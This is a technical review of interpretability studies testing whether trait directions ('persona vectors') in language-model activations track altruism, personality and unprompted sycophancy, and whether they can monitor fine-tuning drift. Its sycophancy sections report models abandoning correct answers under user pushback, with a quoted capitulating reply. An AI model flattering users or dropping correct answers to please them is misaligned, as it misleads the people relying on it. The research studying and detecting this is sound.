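# Do trait directions in language models track unprompted behaviour and the effects of fine-tuning?

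## What a trait direction is and what it means for it to track a trait

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it carries a long vector of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at a particular layer and token an activation. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

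Much work on the inner workings of language models treats directions in the residual stream as meaningful. A trait direction is one that researchers take to represent a trait such as sycophancy, hostility or dishonesty. Chen and colleagues called such directions "persona vectors" in 2025, and many later authors use the term.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a simple fine-tuning adapter can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream, and that if this vector lies along a trait direction, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. To find out whether a particular fine-tuned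 model works this way, someone has to measure its activations.

### Building a direction

Most studies follow the recipe of Chen and colleagues with small changes. A language model turns a plain-language description of the trait into pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). One prompt in each pair tells the model under study to show the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite. The model then answers the same questions under both. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and marking of short answers, uses five instruction variants per side and 20 questions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for a direction for altruism by putting five encouraging and five discouraging prefixes before each of 50 moral dilemmas.

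Models don't always do as the prompt asks, so researchers filter the responses. Another language model, the judge, scores each response for the trait from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang keep a pair only if the encouraged response scores at least 50 and the discouraged one scores below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also requires a minimum coherence score, which matters for partly trained models that can barely form sentences. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps 240 traits, keeps a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart.

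In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not build an "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because the model refused to write any positive examples.

For the responses that survive, the researcher records the residual stream at one layer for every response token and averages over the tokens, so that each response yields a single vector. Averaging those vectors on each side and subtracting one mean from the other gives the direction. In the notation of Zeng and colleagues, lightly simplified:

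$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set of responses that do not, and $h(x)$ is the average activation at a chosen layer over the tokens of response $x$. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway up the model, and Sun and Zhang use layer 20 of 28.

Both sets of responses come from a model that was told how to behave. The difference between them therefore includes hostility and anything else that accompanies an instruction to be hostile, perhaps a theatrical tone or compliance with an odd request. This construction doesn't guarantee that the model's activations vary along the same direction when it flatters or lies without being told to.

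### Mean difference or trained probe

The main alternative to the mean difference is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two. Unlike the mean difference, which requires no fitting, logistic regression (the usual probe) fits a boundary between activations with the behaviour and activations without it, and its direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

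The probe and the mean difference point in different directions because the probe accounts for how widely examples scatter within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the ideal probe as $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. This probe is ideal when both classes have the same bell-shaped scatter. In a two-dimensional example, the class means differ by (3, 4), and examples within each class have variance 9 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The probe divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, giving (0.33, 4), which points almost straight along the second axis. It separates the classes better, with their means 4.1 standard deviations apart along the probe and 2.5 along the mean difference. But activations move along the mean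 difference, not the probe, as the trait comes and goes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter and the mean difference a pattern.

In real models, the mean-difference direction and the trained probe's direction can be nearly perpendicular. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between system prompts and users, computed both from the same data and found a mean absolute cosine of 0.069 between them, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. So a trait may still be readable when the mean difference gives a weak reading, and a strong reading from a trained probe is poor evidence about the persona vector for the same trait.

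### Taking a reading

To read a trait from an activation, we project the activation onto the trait direction. We scale the direction to length 1, multiply it by the activation coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. For example, the direction (3, 4) has length 5, so its unit vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the projection of the activation (1, 2) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Geometrically, the projection is how far along the direction a perpendicular from the activation lands.

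Some authors, such as Sun and Zhang, skip the scaling and multiply by the raw vector, which in this example would give 11 instead of 2.2. Activations rank the same along a given direction either way, but absolute values aren't comparable across papers or traits. The projection discards anything perpendicular to the direction, so the activation (3, 0.5) also has a projection of 2.2.

Steering along a trait direction automatically raises the projection onto it. Adding twice the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (1, 2) gives (2.2, 3.6), which raises the projection by exactly 2, from 2.2 to 4.2, whatever text the model goes on to write. A higher projection at the steered layer is therefore no evidence that the direction tracks a trait.

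### Three claims that are easy to run together

The within-model claim is that when a single model is neither steered nor instructed to show a trait, its responses that show more of the trait tend to have higher projections. The evidence is either a correlation between projection and trait score or an AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random response with the trait has a higher projection than a random response without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

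The fine-tuning claim is that models that gain more of a trait during fine-tuning also move further along the trait's direction. To measure this movement, researchers run the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtract the earlier mean activation from the later one, and project the difference onto the direction. Even a large change in activations can have a projection of zero. For example, a shift of (4, −3) has length 5, but its projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

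The steering claim is that adding the direction changes behaviour.

The within-model claim can be true when the fine-tuning claim is false. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the layers after the one where the researcher measures the projection. The model's behaviour changes, but its activations on the prompt at the measured layer do not, so the projection misses the effect of training even if it predicted behaviour well in the original model.

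### Why a successful push does not establish tracking

A push can produce a behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using two perpendicular directions inside one component of a model. Activation along the first direction differs between two kinds of prompt but does not affect the later layers. Activation along the second, which they call dormant, is constant across prompts and so plays no part in normal behaviour, but changing it would affect the later layers.

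In a two-dimensional example, the ignored direction is the first coordinate and the dormant direction is the second. Prompts of one kind give the activation (1, 0), and prompts of the other kind give (−1, 0). Pushing along the dormant direction changes the output, but every natural activation has a projection of exactly 0 on it, so the projection cannot correlate with behaviour. Successful steering along a direction therefore does not imply that the direction tracks a trait.

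A direction halfway between the two is more misleading because it passes both tests. Its unit vector is (0.71, 0.71), and the projections of the two kinds of prompt are 0.71 and −0.71, which separates them perfectly. Raising the second projection to match the first changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The dormant coordinate now has a value that no prompt gives it, and the output changes only for that reason. So a direction that both reads and steers may read through one component and steer through another, unrelated one.

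Researchers dispute how often this happens. Makelov and colleagues found cases in two tasks, tracking names in a sentence and recalling facts, and argued that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than the inner layers they examined. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues contest the dormant-pathway interpretation, and they add a different diagnosis. Directions trained to have a large effect often change the output more than swapping in the entire activation does. In one published case, a sentiment direction scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to training objectives that reward a bigger effect. A mean difference has no such objective, which counts in favour of trait directions. However, researchers often pick the layer where steering works best, which can still introduce some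 selection for larger effects.

Steering may also put the model into states it would never reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Because prompts are countable and the space of activations is continuous, this is true of tiny nudges as well as large ones, so the theorem doesn't show how far steered activations are from natural ones. Measured distances are more informative. Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts for steered activations in three widely used models and found none that came close. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including patching along a mean difference, produce activations further from natural ones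 than natural ones are from each other. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. The difference is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway.

Steering also fails to single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with vectors that have no effect on the output, at least to a linear approximation. Adding one to a steering vector leaves the steering result unchanged, but it can greatly change how activations from the same responses project onto the vector. For example, if later layers ignore the third coordinate, (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) steer identically. The activations (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −5) both project to 2.2 on the first vector, but to about 5.5 and −3.8 on the second.

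Successful steering also doesn't show that fine-tuning changes a trait by shifting the model along $v$. If a push along $v$ makes a model hostile, then that shift is enough to cause hostility, but other changes may cause it too. Training can make any change to the weights that lowers its loss, which may not involve a shift along $v$.

### Why good tracking does not guarantee control

The reverse inference, that a direction which varies with a trait also causes it, fails for a simpler reason. The direction can vary with the trait because it marks something that accompanies the trait, while later layers use other information. Makelov's ignored direction is the extreme example, since it gives a perfect reading but has no effect on the model's output.

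Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report something close to this in Gemma 2-2B. They asked the model about real places and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). Its activations separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 on, yet adding the mean-difference direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. This is an imperfect parallel with traits, since the direction detects a property of the question and the behaviour at issue is refusal. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, report a closer parallel. In the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) of three models, they found directions that detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added.

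Weak detection of a trait is even less assurance that a direction affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines models that flip their answers. Removing a direction that scored 0.632 as a detector, well above the scores from shuffled labels, had no effect on behaviour. Removing one that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 cut flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but statistically significant detection was clearly not enough to ensure that removing a direction would change behaviour.

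Steering can also fail to raise a trait's score much because the score is already high. Zeng and colleagues sorted 53 traits in two models and labelled a trait "natural" if its baseline score was at least 70 and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, met this definition in both models. When steering barely changes such a trait's score, the projection onto its direction may still track ordinary variation between responses.

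### What a fair test needs

The measure of behaviour has to be independent of the direction, but in many designs the same judge model selects the responses that define the direction and scores the behaviour that the direction is supposed to track. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and acknowledge the circularity. When they steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward forgiveness in a trust game, the judge rated the responses as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. Counts of dollars sent, or of correct answers abandoned under pressure, do not depend on how a judge rates tone.

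The token position of the reading matters too. A projection averaged over response tokens may reflect only the hostile words the model has just written. A reading at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, avoids this problem. Sadeghi and Becker take one of their readings there when they test whether the model can answer correctly.

The test prompts must differ from those used to extract the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, evaluate on 20 neutral prompts that share nothing with their extraction prompts. The layer should also be chosen on separate data, because trying thirty layers and reporting the best one on the same data inflates the correlation. To test unprompted expression, the prompts should also contain no instructions about the trait. If some prompts encourage the trait and others discourage it, the correlation across all of them can be high even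 when the projection is uninformative within each group.

Finally, a trait direction has to track the trait better than unrelated directions do. Galeone and colleagues use 100 random directions as controls for steering, and readings need a similar control. Random directions are easy to beat, because two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Directions for other traits are a harder and more useful control. Beckmann and Butlin report, from the work of Chen and colleagues, that different persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning. If readings along the directions for hostility, flattery and humour all shift by the same amount, we can tell that the model changed but not which trait changed. Surface features of the text also need a control. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best probe reached 0.97, and the proper comparison was a classifier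 that used only surface features, which scored 17 points lower but still well above chance.

Measuring the correlation between shifts along a trait direction and changes in the trait requires many fine-tuned models, because each one supplies a single data point. Running a thousand prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning gives a precise estimate of that model's shift, but it doesn't add data points.

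## Readings when instructions induce the trait

Researchers can test a trait direction on a single model by instructing the model to show more or less of the trait and checking whether the projection onto the direction rises and falls with the trait score. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning dozens of models to see how their activations shift. It is also the test a trait direction is most likely to pass, because the direction is computed from responses to the same kind of instructions.

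### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang ran the test on Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using their altruism direction. The model played six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, any money the model sends triples, and the other player decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. The other two games are a Prisoner's Dilemma and a fishing game in which the stock collapses if the players take more than 100 fish between them.

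Sun and Zhang sampled 50 responses per game across eleven conditions: five prefixes that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no prefix. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for altruism, and they computed the projection from the average activation over the response tokens. In each game, the altruistic prefixes raised both the ratings and the projections. Games where these prefixes produced higher ratings also had higher projections.

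This result is positive, but its strength is hard to judge because Sun and Zhang compare averages and give no correlation coefficient. They also seem to have tested the direction with the same ten prefixes they used to build it, so only the games were new. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a reason to worry about reusing prefixes. He built directions for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, and wrapped identical tasks in different pairs of framings. Two directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine of 0.9995 even when the tasks differed, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Noël measured activations on prompts, not responses, and being tested isn't a trait, so the figures may not carry over to altruism. Still, the game result would be more convincing if it held with new prefixes.

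### Is selfishness the other end of the direction?

The self-interested prefixes had much less effect than the altruistic ones. Ratings were low and projections were negative with a self-interested prefix, but both were about the same with no prefix. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default, or that the direction may capture altruism but not its opposite, in which case selfish and altruistic behaviour don't lie on one axis.

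The model's choices give the first explanation some support. Without steering, it gives away an average of $15 out of $100 in the Dictator Game, so a selfish prefix can't reduce its generosity by much. Sun and Zhang cite steering results for the second explanation. Steering the model weakly away from altruism made its choices slightly more selfish, but steering it harder increased its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. This evidence seems weak, because strong steering in either direction also made the responses less coherent, and sometimes the model's final choice no longer matched its stated reasoning. The higher offers may just result from that disruption.

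In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for opposite personality traits, including compassion and self-interest, and found strongly negative cosines between the opposites. This may reflect how the prompts were written rather than a single underlying axis. If the prompts that suppress compassion effectively ask for self-interest, the two directions come from nearly the same contrast with the sign reversed, so a negative cosine would be expected.

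Projections onto the altruism direction can't settle the question on their own, because different activations can have the same projection. Suppose the average activation is (4, 0) under altruistic prefixes, (0, 0) under selfish prefixes and (0, 3) with no prefix. The altruism direction runs along the first coordinate, so the selfish and default activations both have a projection of 0, even though they are 3 units apart. Measuring the distance between the selfish and default activations would help. So would using a game in which the model is generous by default, because selfish prefixes could then lower both the ratings and the projections.

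### Ratings and choices

The games have an advantage over most tests of trait directions because they produce a choice as well as text. The choice may not match the text, and Sun and Zhang show this most clearly with steering.

In the Dictator Game, adding three times the altruism vector raised the altruism ratings of the model's language and increased its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. In the Apology Game, adding five times the vector tripled the altruism rating but raised the sum offered by only half.

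The mismatch was worse for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness direction in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player with a bad record. Steering toward forgiveness raised the ratings in all eight, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a choice between partners, and in a game where the model could pay $5 to fine a player $15 for taking too much. In the Trust Game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and to stress what it might gain by investing.

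The judge can be defended, since sending a small sum is a reasonable way to restore trust after a betrayal. On that reading, though, "forgiveness" covers both a way of talking and a willingness to risk money, and a projection could track one without the other. The steering results don't show which one the projection tracks without steering. For the prompt conditions, Sun and Zhang report that altruistic prefixes led to more giving, but they don't correlate the projection with the dollars given. The projection probably tracks the language more closely, because a judge selected the responses used to build the direction based on how they read.

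*The Personality Illusion* (2025) supports that guess. It prompted models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulating persona and tested which measurements could detect it. The models' self-reported traits reliably revealed the persona, but their sycophancy and risk-taking on tasks did not. An instruction can therefore change how a model describes itself with little effect on what it does, so a projection that responds to the instruction may reflect only the self-description.

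A projection may also respond to the traits of someone other than the model. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built 385 trait directions from first-person responses by Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, then had the model read dialogue by 877 characters. The dialogue contained almost no explicit trait words. For each character, the paper compared the readings along all 385 directions with an existing profile of that character's traits. The correlation was positive for 94.9% of characters, with a median of 0.328. The directions therefore pick up traits in text that the model reads but did not write. Sun and Zhang, however, found some separation between self and others. A direction built from expectations about other people's altruism changed the model's predictions of their generosity more than the direction for its own altruism did.

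One way to avoid this problem is to define the direction by the model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would pick, and found a direction that tracked the model's preferences as different prompts shifted them. This is better evidence about behaviour than a rating of tone, although the direction comes from a probe trained on task preferences, not from a mean difference for a trait.

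### Estimating a model's default traits

The game study compares a model's readings under different prompts. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to go further by turning a reading into a score for the model's default personality. They apply their method, persona-vector neutrality interpolation (PVNI), to the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

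The model answers the same questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that discourages it and a neutral prompt. A judge scores the promoted and discouraged responses, which gives two anchor scores, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. PVNI then uses the mean activations $\bar h$ under the three prompts to work out how far the neutral responses lie along the line from the discouraged end to the promoted end:

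$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \hat s = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$$

The method sets $c$ to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. For example, if the mean activations are (0, 0) for the discouraged responses, (4, 0) for the promoted ones and (1, 3) for the neutral ones, then $c$ is 4/16, or 0.25. With anchor scores of 10 and 90, the model's default score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30. The neutral activation is three times as far off the line as along it, but the distance off the line does not affect the score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line, the same difficulty that the altruism direction raises.

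Ma and colleagues validate PVNI by its stability. They rewrote the questions or the role-play instructions in ten ways and measured how much the scores varied. For every trait in all three models, PVNI's scores had a lower standard deviation than those from two standard personality questionnaires or a judge's scores for open-ended answers. This doesn't show that PVNI is accurate, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would have no variation at all. Ma and colleagues also generate neutral responses but don't have the judge score them, which would be the most direct check on PVNI's estimate. The supporting theory doesn't establish accuracy either, because it assumes that trait scores change roughly linearly along the direction.

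The judged open-ended answers are the closest thing to an independent comparison. These are the means and standard deviations for two of the traits when the questions varied:

| Model | Extraversion, judged answers | Extraversion, PVNI | Neuroticism, judged answers | Neuroticism, PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |
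| Mistral-7B | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 | 15.2 ± 5.0 | 35.2 ± 1.4 |

For neuroticism, PVNI and the judged scores put the models in the same order, but PVNI's scores for Llama and Mistral are about 20 points higher. For extraversion, the order is exactly reversed. This shows that a stable reading can differ a lot from the rated behaviour, but it doesn't show that PVNI fails, because the judged extraversion scores are so noisy that their order may be wrong.

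Across all five traits and three models, the 15 pairs of mean scores have a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation is this high almost entirely because both methods give these models high agreeableness and low neuroticism, so it provides little evidence about whether PVNI can identify which model is more extraverted.

### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

The same thing can happen when the groups are prompts instead of traits. Suppose a model gives three responses under a prompt that discourages hostility, with (projection, hostility score) pairs of (1, 12), (2, 10) and (3, 8), and three under a prompt that encourages it, with pairs of (11, 82), (12, 80) and (13, 78). The correlation across all six responses is 0.98, but within each prompt it is −1, so responses with higher projections are less hostile.

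The pooled correlation is 0.98 because responses to the two prompts are far apart in both projection and score. To compute a correlation, we multiply each response's difference from the mean projection by its difference from the mean score, add up the products, and rescale the total. The gap between the two prompts contributes 1,050 to this total, and the differences within prompts contribute −8. The projection distinguishes the two prompts, but the 0.98 is not evidence that it also tracks differences between responses to the same prompt.

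Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used prompts that ask for intermediate levels of a trait, though instructions still induce the trait. For each trait, a language model wrote 25 system prompts, five at each of five requested levels. They read the projection in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of the system prompt, before the model had written anything. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the projection for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 56% for the lower of sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts.

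More importantly, this regression compares the projection with the level of the trait that the prompt requested, not with ratings of the model's responses. A prompt that asks for extreme toxicity contains different words from one that asks for mild toxicity, so the projection could reflect those words even if the model ignored the request. In the same study, 80 people designed a chatbot and predicted its traits. The study concluded that they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits, but it scored their predictions against the projections, so the conclusion holds only if the projections accurately measure behaviour.

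Researchers can separate the two kinds of correlation by computing the correlation within each prompt and averaging the results, or by subtracting each prompt's mean projection and mean score before pooling. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the first method, but groups by fine-tuning dataset instead of by prompt.

However, a weak correlation within one prompt doesn't prove that a direction is useless, because a forceful instruction may leave little variation to detect. If a model's true hostility under one prompt had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the random error in the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, even a perfect measure of hostility would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the scores. A fair test within one prompt therefore needs a prompt that lets the model's behaviour vary, and preferably several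 ratings of each response to reduce the error.

The prompt can also change which direction represents the trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while prompting the model to play different personas. It found that both the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, and how well the probes worked depended on the persona. A direction extracted from the default assistant may therefore give poorer readings under a system prompt that changes the model's character.

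Which correlation matters depends on the use. A projection that only separates prompts could be enough to detect a malicious system prompt. But many deployed assistants run under one fixed system prompt, and for these the projection needs to pick out the responses that show more of the trait.

Later accounts of Chen and colleagues' monitoring test don't resolve this. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) credits persona vectors with monitoring shifts during training and deployment, and Ma and colleagues likewise mention monitoring drift in deployment. Neither gives a correlation coefficient or distinguishes differences between prompts from differences within one. Feng and colleagues, who reuse the extraction pipeline, report that it reserves half of its 40 questions per trait for validation. That guards against testing on the extraction questions, but a pooled correlation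 on new questions could still come entirely from the difference between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it.

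## Readings during unprompted sycophancy

Sycophancy is convenient for testing readings without instructions, because models often show it unasked. In two studies covering four small open models, a user's objection led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 41% to 52% of cases.

### Three behaviours with one name

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean giving up a correct answer under pushback (capitulation), agreeing with a user's opinion, or praising the user. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) both study capitulation. In each, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, the model answers again, and a judge checks both answers.

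In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) study sycophancy about both facts and opinions. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asks a model whether it agrees with each of two opposite views.

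Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compare praise, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, look for three motives behind agreement: keeping harmony, winning approval and avoiding conflict.

Only some of these studies label behaviour that the model produced without being told how to act:

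| Study | Behaviour | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Capitulation | The model's own replies, with no role instruction |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Capitulation | The model's own replies, with no role instruction |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving way on a fact or an opinion | The model's own last reply, with no role instruction; GPT-5-mini wrote the earlier turns |
| Buchan | Agreement with opinions and facts | The model's own replies, under an instruction to be a friend in casual conversation |
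| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement and praise | Examples that the researchers constructed |
| Jain and colleagues | Three motives for agreeing | Role instructions, plus a check on scenarios without them |

Even an uninstructed change of answer isn't always sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. In the experiments by Aamir and Bin Adil, though, objections turned about 42% of correct answers into wrong ones and only about 13% of wrong answers into correct ones.

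### Near-perfect detection of capitulation

Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites common misconceptions. They then politely questioned the models' answers. Gemma kept a correct answer on 31% of questions and gave one up on 21%. They trained linear probes to tell these two groups apart.

In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. If the probe data kept the 31:21 ratio, always guessing that the model held firm would score about 60%.

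They then steered each component along its probe's direction, away from sycophancy. These are the percentages of initially correct answers that the model lost:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction, MLPs | 42.6 | 44.7 |
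| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering worked only in the attention heads. In Llama, random directions helped just as much as the residual-stream and MLP directions. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. If that was the test set, steering Gemma's heads took it from 35 lost answers out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be noise. Llama's fall, from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, is much harder to dismiss as noise.

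These results don't rule out steering sycophancy through the residual stream, because a probe's direction can differ greatly from the mean difference. Baez and colleagues steered the residual stream of the larger Gemma-3-12B along mean differences and changed its rate of giving way by up to 68 percentage points on facts and 80 on opinions.

### No usable reading before the reply

Aamir and Bin Adil tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions. They took the reading at the last token of the prompt, after the user's objection and before the model's second answer. The user objected with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a claim that everyone else disagreed. A judge sorted the second answers into flips to a wrong answer, holds, and abandonments, where the model dropped its answer without choosing another. The researchers excluded abandonments when they computed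 the direction.

Some questions produce more flips than others, so a plain mean difference could pick up the topic of the question. To prevent this, they compared flips and holds on the same question:

$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar h_q^{\text{flip}} - \bar h_q^{\text{hold}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions with at least one flip and one hold, and the two terms in brackets are the average activations for each outcome on question $q$. The set contains 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

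In a pilot on Qwen with 52 conversations, the direction had an AUROC of 0.814 when tested on the same conversations used to build it, but only 0.53 when whole questions were held out for testing. The first score was inflated because each activation's random variation was included in the mean for its own label, which shifted that activation's projection towards the correct side. With 1,536 dimensions and 52 examples, this effect can separate even meaningless labels.

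The full study held out each question in turn. The researchers also shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce. They decided before the test that success required both an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

Neither model passed, although Qwen's best layer scored 0.582, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. Llama's best layer scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Qwen's small margin is doubtful because 0.582 is the highest score from 28 layers, while the shuffled average of 0.504 appears to be for a single layer. Since the direction failed, the researchers didn't test whether removing it changed behaviour.

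As a control, the study used the same procedure to find a direction separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored 1.000 in both models. This confirms that the code works, but the test is easy because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. A control with a known but faint signal would better test the method's sensitivity. Still, the thresholds suggest that the study could have detected an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65, so it would probably have found a moderate signal.

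### Scale, labels or method

Model size may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since the null result comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the positive one from models of 3 to 4 billion. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* supports a role for size, but the highest of its three detection scores mentioned earlier was 0.778, far from near-perfect separation. For size to explain the whole difference, separation would have to go from almost absent to almost perfect between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

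The two studies' labels differ too little to explain much of the difference in their results. Both label what the model did when nobody told it to be sycophantic. Genadi and colleagues had the judge choose only between correct and incorrect, so abandoned answers probably counted as sycophantic. In the other study, abandoned answers made up only 1.4% of Qwen's conversations and 8.2% of Llama's.

The position of the reading is a more likely explanation. Genadi and colleagues don't specify their probes' token position, but their attention analysis covers the apology and the second answer. If the probes also read activations there, they could detect words such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" instead of a tendency to give way. High accuracy in the early layers, before the model has done much processing, fits this explanation.

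Baez and colleagues found that word frequencies alone revealed factual sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B almost as well as activations did. Their probe, read at the end of the reply, had an AUROC of 0.98, and a classifier that saw only word frequencies in the text scored 0.97. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had a slightly larger advantage, scoring 0.91 against 0.88 for factual sycophancy and 0.92 against 0.84 for opinion sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which reads activations at the ends of sentences while models reason, found that text classifiers beat its probes by 8.7% in one model, Falcon-H1R.

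In a larger model, Llama-3-8B, Buchan used activations at the last prompt token, before the reply began, to predict whether the model would agree with a statement. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.81 on new topics. But the statements included obvious truths and falsehoods as well as opinions, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising which statements are true.

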